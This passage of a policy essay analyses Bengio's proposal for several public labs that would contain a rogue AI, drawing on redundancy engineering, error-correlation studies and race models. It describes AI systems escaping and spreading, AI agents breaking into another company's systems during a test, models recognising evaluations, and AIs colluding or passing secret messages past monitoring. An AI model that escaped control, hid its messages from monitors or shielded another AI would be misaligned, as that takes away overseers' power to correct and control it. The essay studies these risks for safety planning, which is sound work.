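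In December Bengio published a full essay on the idea, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025). His summary of the essay lists three catastrophic risks: chaos caused by weak actors, the concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. Reducing either of the first two can increase the other, which is the same difficulty he saw in licensing. A network of several trusted labs is one way to balance these two risks. The summary does not mention the labs, but it is only a few lines long, so the omission is weak evidence that he had lost interest in them.

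The phrase "public good" fits the 2023 design imperfectly. Economists use it for something, such as clean air, that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Protection from a rogue AI could be a public good in this sense, but the labs' secret models could not, because the plan depends on denying most people access to them.

Bengio also told The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, that regulators lack the expertise to police the most advanced models, and that developers should have to submit their products to independent auditors or insurers. This would put some of the cost of safety on the companies, and it could start without an international agreement. But Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* cites a warning from an AI safety report with contributions from 100 experts that models increasingly recognise when someone is studying them, which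 makes tests before release less reliable. The network's auditors would have the same difficulty with a defensive AI.

Bengio has long favoured slowing AI development. In March 2023, before any of these texts, he signed an open letter calling for a temporary halt to developing more powerful AI. In the 2024 paper, he calls the race to AGI one that "everyone could lose", reports that many leading researchers thought AGI could be only a few years away, and warns that the institutions to control it could take years to negotiate. In a July 2026 interview with GZERO Media (2026), he said that AI was evolving faster than the institutions responsible for overseeing it. If he is right about the pace of both, democracies may need the network before they finish building it, unless the companies slow down or governments make them.

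## Whether several labs can contain the failure of one

Bengio's plan relies on several good AIs being able to counter a rogue one. Engineers call this kind of protection redundancy, in which a spare takes over when a part fails, as a backup generator does in a hospital. The other labs would have a harder task than supplying backup power, because they would have to find and defeat an intelligent opponent.

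### The steps of the argument

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces AI catastrophes from a hazard, through an event, to the harm that follows, so that people can look for a safeguard at each stage. Bengio's argument breaks down in a similar way into five steps, each with its own assumptions:

1. One lab produces a rogue AI. The argument assumes that the other labs do not produce one at the same time.
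2. The other labs have AI systems that are as capable as the rogue AI and still safe. They must have kept up with everything the failed lab knew, including what it learned from models it never released.
3. Someone notices in time. The rogue AI must leave traces before it has spread too far to stop, and people must work out what they are looking at.
4. Defence works at parity, meaning when both sides are equally capable. The attacker must have no large advantage, and the defenders need access to the computers under attack.
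5. The labs contain the rogue AI. They have to find every copy, or at least keep the remaining copies from doing serious harm, without losing control of their own systems.

Equal capability is the most plausible of these today, at least among the companies. The leading companies keep overtaking each other, so if one company's best model went rogue, a rival would probably have a model nearly as capable. A lab that follows the leaders is in a worse position. Open-weight models trail by more in hacking than overall, and hacking is probably the first skill a rogue AI would need. A public lab could match the leaders on average and still be behind in hacking, and even matching them on average would cost a great deal.

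### How reliable containment has to be

Each extra lab could help defend against a rogue AI, but could also produce one. Simple arithmetic shows how good the defence must be to offset this added risk. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose each lab has a 5% chance, *p*, of producing a rogue AI over the next ten years, and one lab's failure makes another's no more likely. The chance that at least one of *n* labs fails is

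$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With one lab this is 5%. With five it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. If a lone lab fails, nobody else can contain its AI, so the chance of disaster is the full 5%. With five labs, the chance of disaster is 22.6% multiplied by the chance that containment fails. If *c* is the chance that containment works, five labs are safer than one when

$$0.226\times(1-c)<0.05$$

so *c* has to be more than about 78%. The more labs there are, the higher the bar:

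| Number of labs | Chance that at least one fails | Containment needed to be safer than one lab |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | – |
| 2 | 9.8% | 49% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 65% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 78% |
| 8 | 33.7% | 85% |

The 5% is a guess, but the result hardly depends on it. Five labs need about 80% containment if each has a 1% chance of failing, and about 70% if each has a 20% chance. Adding labs should also make containment easier because it adds defenders, but the first extra defender probably helps more than the fifth, which is a reason to keep the network small.

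A 78% success rate is harder to reach than it sounds, because several things have to go right in turn. If the other labs have a 90% chance of having an AI that can match the rogue one, a 90% chance of noticing it in time and a 90% chance of then defeating it, they would contain it only 73% of the time, so five labs would be more dangerous than one. To reach 78%, each of the three chances would have to be about 92%.

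#### Adding public labs to today's companies

Several frontier companies already exist and would carry on, so governments are choosing whether to add public labs to them, not between one lab and five. Suppose there are five companies, each with a 5% chance of failure, and governments add three public labs, each with a 1% chance because no investors are hurrying them. The chance of at least one failure rises only from 22.6% to 24.9%.

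Now suppose that today's companies and governments would contain half of all failures. The chance of disaster without the public labs is then 11.3%. Adding the labs lowers it if they raise containment above about 55%, which means stopping roughly one in eleven of the rogue AIs that would otherwise escape. This makes a much better case for the network than the comparison with a single lab does.

The result depends on how careful both the public labs and the companies are. If the public labs were as risky as the companies, at 5% each, containment would have to reach 66%. If the public labs were careful but the new competition made the companies hurry, raising each company's risk from 5% to 6%, containment would have to reach 61%.

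Three more labs might help even if five rich companies could not contain the rogue AI between them, mainly because the companies have no duty to defend anyone else and little reason to prepare for a rival's accident. Bengio's labs would work only on this kind of defence, and they would already be working with the security agencies. Expecting them to raise the chance of containment by five percentage points seems modest, provided they do not fail for the same reason as everyone else.

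### Failures with a common cause

A common-cause failure happens when one fault makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration damaged all three parts of a system designed to survive losing one.

In the earlier example, each of the five labs has a 5% risk of failure. If 30% of that risk comes from a cause that strikes all of them at once, such as a hidden flaw in a shared training method, there is a 1.5% chance that every lab fails together, with no good AI left to respond. The total risk cannot fall below 1.5%, however well the labs contain their other failures.

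The shared cause also lowers the chance that at least one lab fails, from 22.6% to about 18%, because some failures happen together instead of separately. Anyone who judged the network by the number of incidents would therefore think it had become safer, although it had lost its protection against the worst case.

A common cause of failure can lie outside the AI. In 2026, Meta and Google each had an incident that arose in tests run by the same outside contractor. The two rivals had separate models, staff and computers, but they shared a weak point because they bought the same service. The network's labs could hire different testers, but if only a few firms are good enough, the labs will end up sharing some testers.

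#### Programs written by separate teams

The classic test of whether separate teams make different mistakes comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without talking to each other, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong on the same input.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson published an experiment testing whether independently written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each to write a program that reads radar signals and decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

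Six of the 27 programs never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The programmers had made the same errors on hard parts of the problem without copying from each other. The shared faults found in the preliminary analysis all involved students from both universities. Several programmers, for example, forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one order. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes. This is a problem for Bengio's network, because frontier researchers also work on the same hard problems and often learned from the same papers.

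Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson's original conclusion was fairly cautious, though. They had tested one small program and wrote that N-version programming could still be useful, but was less reliable than the theory predicted.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used 23 models from several companies, working in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Using AI tools from different vendors did not eliminate the problem, since many programs from different vendors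 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting the occasional terrible program. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed only 419 times. But at the 95th percentile, where results were bad but not extreme, failures fell only from 429 to 419, as happens when two of the three programs contain the same mistake. By analogy, having several labs should protect well against one unusually careless lab but poorly against an error that most of the field is making.

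### Whether different AIs make the same mistakes

Newer studies test language models directly by checking whether they give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. The figures were 42% and 13% for 349 models on a larger leaderboard from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

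More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, having the same developer raised agreement by only about two percentage points once the researchers controlled for accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a different measure that also accounts for each model's confidence. It compared only models from different developers, so the trend does not come from companies reusing their own work.

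Bengio's plan needs the labs' AIs to be highly capable and to fail independently, but in these tests the more capable models fail in more similar ways. He relies on the labs sharing results to keep them at a similar level, and that sharing would probably make their AIs even more alike.

How much the models' errors appear to overlap depends a lot on how people measure it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, and reports correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82. But a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, so even forecasters with nothing in common would show a high correlation. The multiple-choice studies are more convincing because they compare the models' results with what chance would produce.

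A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. On the questions they got wrong, the models chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which programs written by different AI models also failed on the same tests. Combining five of the programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement it would have given if their failures had been independent.

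Containment does not need a majority of sound AIs, though. One might be enough, and the Colombian results are more hopeful on this point, since at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. But nobody could have told which model was right on a given question without knowing the answer. If most of the network's AIs reported that a system was safe and one disagreed, people would need a way to check for themselves whether it was safe.

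#### Why models are alike, and whether labs can make them different

Models may resemble each other because their developers train them on much of the same internet text, with similar methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that even models from separate developers seem to process information in similar ways, and so may share vulnerabilities. Many developers of open models also train them on the answers of a few frontier models, a technique called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that each model trained this way can inherit weaknesses that attackers could exploit. A public lab short of money would be tempted to use distillation to catch up, and could then have the same weakness as the AI it was supposed to stop.

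Wrong answers in an exam are only indirect evidence about rogue AI. Two models could both misread a question about contract law without both developing a goal of self-preservation. But an unwanted goal would also come from training, and the leading labs train their models in similar ways. The studies make a large common cause plausible, but they provide no figure to replace the illustrative 30%.

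Butler and Finelli, at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't show that separately written versions of extremely reliable software fail independently, because the failures are too rare to count. Rogue AIs will hopefully be even rarer, so the labs in the network could never confirm from experience that their failures are independent.

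A government funding several labs could at least look for differences between them on purpose. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers search for ways in which all the parts could fail together, and change the design to remove them. For AI, the government could start with the measurements in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended questions and compressed the texts in pairs. A compression program saves space by finding repeated patterns, so two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together.

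The researchers then checked how often each pair made the same mistakes on ten unrelated tests. The most different pairs shared about 48% less excess error than the most similar pairs. Comparing the meaning of the answers, instead of their patterns, revealed almost nothing. Across all the pairs, the relationship between difference and shared error was fairly weak, and the study does not show that making a model more different would make its failures more independent. But it suggests that the umbrella organisation should measure how different its labs' AIs are, instead of assuming they differ because they come from five separate institutions.

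### Noticing in time

During a test in July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. This supports one part of Bengio's argument, since a lab may not be the first to learn what its own AI has done, and it is useful to have others watching. The incident is less encouraging about speed, because Hugging Face found out after the break-in, and people knew about the attack for a while before they knew that an AI company's own system was behind it.

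That delay could matter a great deal in a worse case. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants played senior US security officials during a huge cyberattack. At first nobody knew who was responsible. After about a week of game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were spreading through computer networks worldwide, for no known reason.

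The responses participants favoured against China, terrorists and a rogue AI were too different to carry out all at once. A government that blamed the wrong one might retaliate against another country while the AI kept spreading. Once they knew the cause, many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI was already in so many systems.

The scenario's designers had decided how far the AI would spread, so the exercise cannot show how likely that is. It is more useful for showing what experienced people found missing. They wanted experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI, work out where an attack came from and build countermeasures, and they noted that most such people work for private companies. They also pointed out that the government could see little of what the AI was doing without help from the owners of the affected networks.

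Bengio's labs could supply the missing experts. A foreign government might also believe their explanation of an attack more readily than one from the company that caused it or from the Pentagon. But the labs would have the same trouble seeing into other people's networks. They would need advance agreements with network owners and a rule that a lab must report an escape at once, even when it is embarrassing.

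### Attack and defence between equals

Defensive AIs could be as intelligent as an attacking AI and still be at a disadvantage. The pessimistic view is that an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while the defenders have to protect everything. For example, when a developer repairs a security flaw, attackers can study the repair to find the flaw and exploit it against anyone who has not yet installed the new version. GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox worked this way. Even if a defensive AI wrote a perfect repair in minutes, millions of people would still have to install it.

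The gap between attack and defense is wider in biology. An engineered virus can spread by itself once released, but defenders have to develop a vaccine, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. An AI as clever as the attacker's would speed up developing the vaccine much more than manufacturing it or persuading people to take it.

Bengio's design also has a problem of its own, because a rogue AI that came from one of the labs might already know the secret defences the others planned to use against it. Secrecy would protect the network from outsiders but do little against a failure inside one of the labs, which is the accident the redundancy argument assumes.

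On the optimistic view, the defenders would have large advantages besides intelligence. They own the data centres and can run thousands of copies of their AI openly, while a rogue AI has to steal computing power and hide. They can also find and fix flaws in their own software before any attack. GPT-6 Cyber, for example, found flaws in Firefox, and nobody can use those flaws against people who have already installed the fixes.

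Some people think this advantage could hold even against superintelligence. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a hopeful RAND paper on designing practical safeguards for US critical infrastructure. As the post argues, a defence that worked there would protect people from accidents, and also from a terrorist, a hostile state or an AI company that tried to take over.

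RAND researchers are less hopeful about stopping an AI that has already spread. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts: setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere, shutting down the global internet, and sending specialised AI tools after the rogue AI. The last is closest to what Bengio has in mind. According to a press summary, Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the researchers found none of them reliable or effective and warned of enormous damage to everyone else.

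Ordinary safety systems usually have a better last resort than those available against a rogue AI. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway that ran two programs to control its signals and turned the signals red if their outputs differed. The trains stopped, which was inconvenient but safe. The nearest equivalent for a rogue AI is shutting down the internet, which would cut off hospitals, banks and the defenders themselves.

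The disagreement is largely about timing. A few labs with good AI and a head start could plausibly contain a system that had just broken into its first outside computers. They would have much less chance after it had copied itself around the world or helped someone release a virus. Preparation therefore matters at least as much as parity, and much of it does not need a frontier lab. Participants in RAND's exercises wanted secure communications, backup systems for power and water, and a plan for finding infected machines and shutting them down. Governments could pay for all of that now, whether or not they build Bengio's network.

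### Whether the AIs would side with each other

Bengio's argument also assumes that the good AIs would fight the rogue one. They might help it instead, or at least fail to report it.

The closest evidence comes from AI judges, models that mark other models' work. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for each model's accuracy. One judge, from the Chinese Qwen family, marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model from Meta as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher against the answer key.

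Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate weaker models because a judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake, which involves no favouritism. For the network, the result could be nearly as bad as favouritism, because a defensive AI that shared the rogue AI's blind spots might examine a dangerous plan and honestly report that nothing was wrong.

Similarity alone would not be enough for deliberate collusion, and the AIs would also have to expect to gain from it. Two AIs that had both picked up a goal of self-preservation might each gain if humans lost the power to switch AI systems off. Even AIs with different goals could agree to cooperate and divide the gains.

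But the AIs would also have good reasons not to make a deal. They would be competing for the same chips and electricity, and they could not sue each other for breaking a promise. An AI that exposed its rival might earn its human operators' trust and get more freedom. The AIs would also have to exchange secret messages while their labs watched for such messages. And a defensive AI that was safe would not seek a deal.

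Accidental agreement between similar AIs seems the more immediate danger, because researchers have already measured it. The labs could test for it by planting a corrupted model and seeing which defensive AIs reported it, although the result would mean less if the AIs recognised the test.

The number of labs also affects how easily people could settle an argument between their AIs. With two labs, each AI might accuse the other of going rogue, and nobody could decide by counting. Computer scientists have a rule for groups of machines in which some may be faulty or lying. As *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) explains, a group of *N* machines can cope with *f* faulty ones if

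$$N\ge 3f+1$$

Four labs could therefore cope with one bad AI, and seven with two. But the rule assumes that the machines fail independently, and the paper warns that this assumption is unsafe for language models. If three of four AIs had the same flaw, they would outvote the only one that was right. The labs would then need evidence that did not come from any of the AIs, such as tamper-proof records of what each system had done and which computers it had used.

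## Sharing results in secret without starting a race

Sharing results would keep Bengio's labs equally capable, but it would make their AIs more alike. The labs would have to balance these two effects, keep their results secret, and avoid racing each other or pushing the companies to go faster.

### What the labs would share

Bengio expects the labs to exchange safety methods, advances in capability and countermeasures against rogue AI. Outsiders would receive only some of the safety methods, any safe by-products and the countermeasures that security agencies deploy.

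His argument that an attacker could study a published defence and get round it applies to some defences more than others. Cryptographers design codes to stay secure even if the enemy knows exactly how they work. But suppose a lab could recognise a rogue AI by the pattern of its internet traffic. An AI that had read about the method could change its pattern, so the lab would have good reason to keep the method secret.

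Secrecy can also keep defensive tools from people who need them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face investigated the attack. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the safeguards on advanced closed models misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models. In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter arguing that defenders need AI comparable to the attackers'. Some of the signatories publish open models themselves, but the Hugging Face case supports their argument. Under Bengio's plan, the victim of such an attack would need a lab or a security agency to lend it a suitable model within hours.

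### Equal but not identical

Suppose one lab discovers a training method that makes its AI much more capable. If the other four labs adopt it, they keep up, but any hidden flaw in the method then affects all five, which is a common-cause failure. If they don't adopt it, they avoid the flaw but may be too weak to contain the first lab's AI.

Keeping the labs apart would probably preserve less diversity than expected, since separate teams often make the same mistakes. The labs would give up a gain in capability to protect a difference that might be small. This favours sharing results, but not all at once.

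Bengio does not say when the labs should share each kind of result. One possible schedule is:

| What a lab has | When to share it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings of accidents and escapes | At once | A delay could let a rogue AI spread |
| Results of safety tests | At once | The other labs can look for the same flaw |
| Countermeasures | Most at once, a few never | A rogue AI from one lab would not know what the others had kept back |
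| Training methods | After a delay | The other labs try their own ideas first |
| Model weights | Never, except for supervised inspection | Copies would make the labs identical and give thieves more targets |

Sharing even test results carries some risk. If every lab used the same tests, they would all miss the same problems, so each lab should also keep some tests of its own.

The hardest choice is how long to delay sharing training methods, because a fixed delay puts the other labs further behind as research speeds up. The umbrella organisation could instead tie the delay to the size of the lead. For example, a lab could keep a method to itself while its best model was no more than four points ahead of the others on Epoch's index (about half the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5), but would have to share it once the lead grew beyond that. Outside auditors would need to run the tests,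 because a lab could hide its best model to avoid sharing its method.

### Los Alamos and Livermore

The United States has run two nuclear weapons labs this way since 1952. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, built the first atomic bombs. Livermore, in California, opened as a second design lab after the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, much sooner than Western experts expected. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022) credits the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller with arguing for a second lab to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb.

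Livermore's own historian, Hacker (1993), thinks the usual story of the lab's founding, with Teller against a complacent establishment, is partisan and incomplete. *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* points out that Lawrence already had a site there for a giant particle accelerator, and that young physicists from his Berkeley lab had just run a successful experiment in a nuclear test. Robert Oppenheimer and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission both later testified that they changed their minds about a second lab partly because these people could staff it. Governments that want several frontier labs will also need experienced staff for each one.

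The government told Livermore to work on different designs from those at Los Alamos. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes this partly as protection against groupthink. Livermore's first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, but by 1955 the lab was succeeding. The labs went on to hold more than 50 formal design competitions. When a test went wrong, they shared the results to find the flaw.

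Review between the labs caught at least one large mistake. Livermore had developed and begun testing an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb when Los Alamos showed that it would not work. The reviewers came from outside the project but had the expertise to judge it, which is what Bengio wants from the labs he proposes. But the National Academies found that such reviews were less frequent and less formal during the Cold War than they are now, and often followed a failed test.

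The rivalry also produced more dangerous weapons. Competition led to warheads small enough to fit on submarine missiles. The National Academies count this as a success because the labs were supposed to strengthen the US deterrent. Sybil Francis, whose doctoral thesis, *Warhead politics*, is about the competition, said it played an essential role in the emergence of intercontinental missiles, according to a press article reposted in Philosophy of Science Portal's *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (2011). The Soviet threat would have driven much of this work anyway, so it is hard to say how much the rivalry added. But public funding and a shared mission clearly did not stop the two labs from competing on capability.

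The nuclear weapons labs could also settle arguments by setting off a bomb, and the United States carried out 1,032 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992. According to an article by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the labs need each other's reviews more now that they can no longer test their ideas as they once did. Bengio's labs would be in that position from the start, because nobody can release a rogue AI to see whether the defences work.

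### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. It has four main ingredients:

- Capability, *c*, is a team's skill at building AI. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- Safety effort, *s*, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team chooses its own.
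- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- Information is what the teams know about capability: nothing, only their own, or everyone's.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

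Take the case in which nobody knows any team's capability. With *n* identical teams, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Taking the win from a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and it has now made that win more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

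$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose *s* = 0.2, and the chance is 80%. Each of the five is less likely to win than each of the two, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

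The paper's formulas for all three information cases give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0% | 40% | 22% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every comparison here except when *μ* is high and teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

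When the highest score always wins, information makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is only just ahead will cut safety to stay there. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to a two-player version, so that the weaker side sometimes wins. They found that knowing everyone's capability is then safer than knowing only one's own, unless small leads almost decide the race. Players who learn they are far apart compete less, and this usually outweighs the danger from players who learn they are close.

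Small leads in frontier AI have not mattered much so far, because the top labs keep overtaking each other. That is a reason for labs to tell rivals how capable their own models are. But if AI-driven research lets a small lead grow by itself, sharing this information could become dangerous.

### Whether a shared mission is enough

Nonprofit labs should have less enmity toward each other than companies do, because none of them loses sales when another succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, and Bengio's plan includes all three.

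Low enmity may still not be enough for labs that are nearly equal. When everyone's capability is known, the leading team's safety effort in the model is

$$s=\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

where *Δ* is its lead over the second team, again up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses *s* = 0.2, an 80% chance of disaster. Cutting enmity to 0.1 lets it choose complete safety. But if the labs then share so well that the lead shrinks to 0.02, *s* falls back to 0.2. Bengio wants the labs to be as equal as possible, which is the most dangerous situation in this model unless enmity disappears altogether. Los Alamos and Livermore suggest that it would not, since labs also compete for budgets and prestige.

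Being far behind can be dangerous too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a race game were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were losing. Keeping the labs equally advanced would remove that temptation. The game is simplified, so it is only weak evidence of how strong the temptation would be for a real lab.

A better reason to think Bengio's labs could escape the race is that they would share their discoveries, which teams in the Armstrong model never do. Sharing changes what a lab gains by hurrying. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that choose how much of their compute to devote to making AI more capable. Faster research improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but adds to a risk of catastrophe that all the labs share.

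Gan's main scenario assumes that three labs racing at full speed have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. The model gives 53% with two labs and 81% with four or five. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan measures risk as cumulative hazard, on a scale where 1.39 corresponds to the 75% chance. A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if it removes at least 0.083 of hazard, while under a common rule for all the labs, removing 0.0025 is enough. Most of this difference comes from labs competing for the prize, and the rest from each lab counting only its own share of the danger.

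If every lab publishes its discoveries immediately, both causes disappear. No lab can get ahead, and each lab's research moves all of them closer to danger, so each has reason to take the full risk into account. In the model, the labs then slow down as much as they would under a common rule.

That is encouraging for the network, but Gan says the race would return if labs delayed sharing, kept research private, or faced rivals outside the group. Delaying the sharing of training methods to protect diversity would therefore revive some of the competition, though outside rivals are a bigger problem. I think the delay is still worthwhile, because labs with no products to sell would gain much less from a short lead than the companies Gan describes.

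### The race outside the network

The network might not make the companies race harder. In Gan's model, an extra lab speeds up the others because it might take the commercial prize, which a nonprofit lab that sells nothing cannot do. The nonprofit lab would still compete with companies for chips and researchers, and a company might rush its products out if it feared that a better public model would lead to stricter rules. Even a small increase in the companies' risk would matter, because the network would then have to contain more of their failures to be worth adding.

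Keeping the network's models secret would make it harder for everyone to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each race, pause or move at any speed in between. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and the danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. If the danger is great enough, both firms can have a selfish reason to hold back. But a firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a model can build a larger lead before its rival responds, and the longer it can hide its progress, the harder it is for both firms to keep holding back.

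Bengio's labs might never release their best models, so a company thinking of slowing down could not tell whether the labs were slowing down too. China would have the same problem. The labs could let independent inspectors publish how capable the models were without revealing how the labs had built them. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, this would usually reduce the risk as well.

The network would also have to keep up with the fastest company. If OpenAI doubled its pace, the labs would have to speed up or give up on matching a rogue AI from OpenAI. This need not start a new race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firm behind can run at full speed until it catches up, while the leader pauses. But because the network would have to keep up, it could not slow the frontier by itself.

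Sharing might persuade some outsiders not to race at all. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a deal in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The network could offer safety methods and medical discoveries to countries that agreed not to build frontier models. Such deals work only for some gaps in capability between the two sides. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) summarises the related finding that the leader has a reason to share when they are not too close. The deal is therefore more promising for a country with no frontier lab than for China.

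### Theft and leaks

A network has more buildings to guard than a single lab, and more people with access to its secrets. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 2% chance each year of having its most important secrets stolen, independently of the others. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such theft is 18% with a single site and 64% with five. It therefore matters what each site holds, because if every lab had all the weights and methods, a thief would need to get into only the weakest one.

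*AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls protecting weights from the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. A thief could remove the safeguards from a stolen model and pass it on, and a state that stole one could wipe out years of technological lead and make the race worse. The network would lose even more, because the thief would have an AI as capable as the defenders' and could practise attacks against it. The paper discusses hardware that would physically protect the weights, which could help if every site used it.

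Guards and locked-down computers do less to stop employees. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that insiders already have passwords and know the systems. It describes a man charged in the US with stealing AI trade secrets from Google to start a company in China, and an intern reported to have sabotaged the training of a model. Neither case involved the proven theft of a frontier model's weights, but both show how much a company has to trust its staff. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that powerful internal models also increase the damage a malicious insider can do.

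The labs would be less exposed to distillation than companies that sell access to their models. Distillation lets competitors copy some of a model's abilities using only its answers. Martindale (2026) explains in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that companies may be able to stop direct attempts fairly easily, but that it is harder to stop people buying other users' conversations. A lab with no public users would have few conversations to leak, though its defensive AI would still produce answers for the security agencies.

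Training methods are harder to protect than weights. A lab can keep huge files on a few closely watched machines, but a researcher can remember the main idea behind a method and take it to another employer. Sharing a method with four more labs might reveal it to hundreds more people. This is another reason to delay sharing methods and to give them only to the teams that need them. The labs could also agree not to hire each other's staff without a waiting period, although that would make recruitment harder.

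A rogue AI could also use the links between the labs to attack them. If the labs' computers automatically ran each other's code, an AI that had taken over one lab could spread to the rest before anyone noticed. The labs could reduce this danger by exchanging written reports instead of code and having each lab rebuild methods from the descriptions. Rebuilding would take longer, but it might expose mistakes that copying the code would have passed on.

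## One joint project or several labs

Bengio's labs would need elaborate rules for sharing secrets because there would be several of them. To avoid this problem, some writers propose a joint project, a single frontier AI effort run by one government or by several together. The more ambitious versions would also close every other frontier lab.

### The case for a single project

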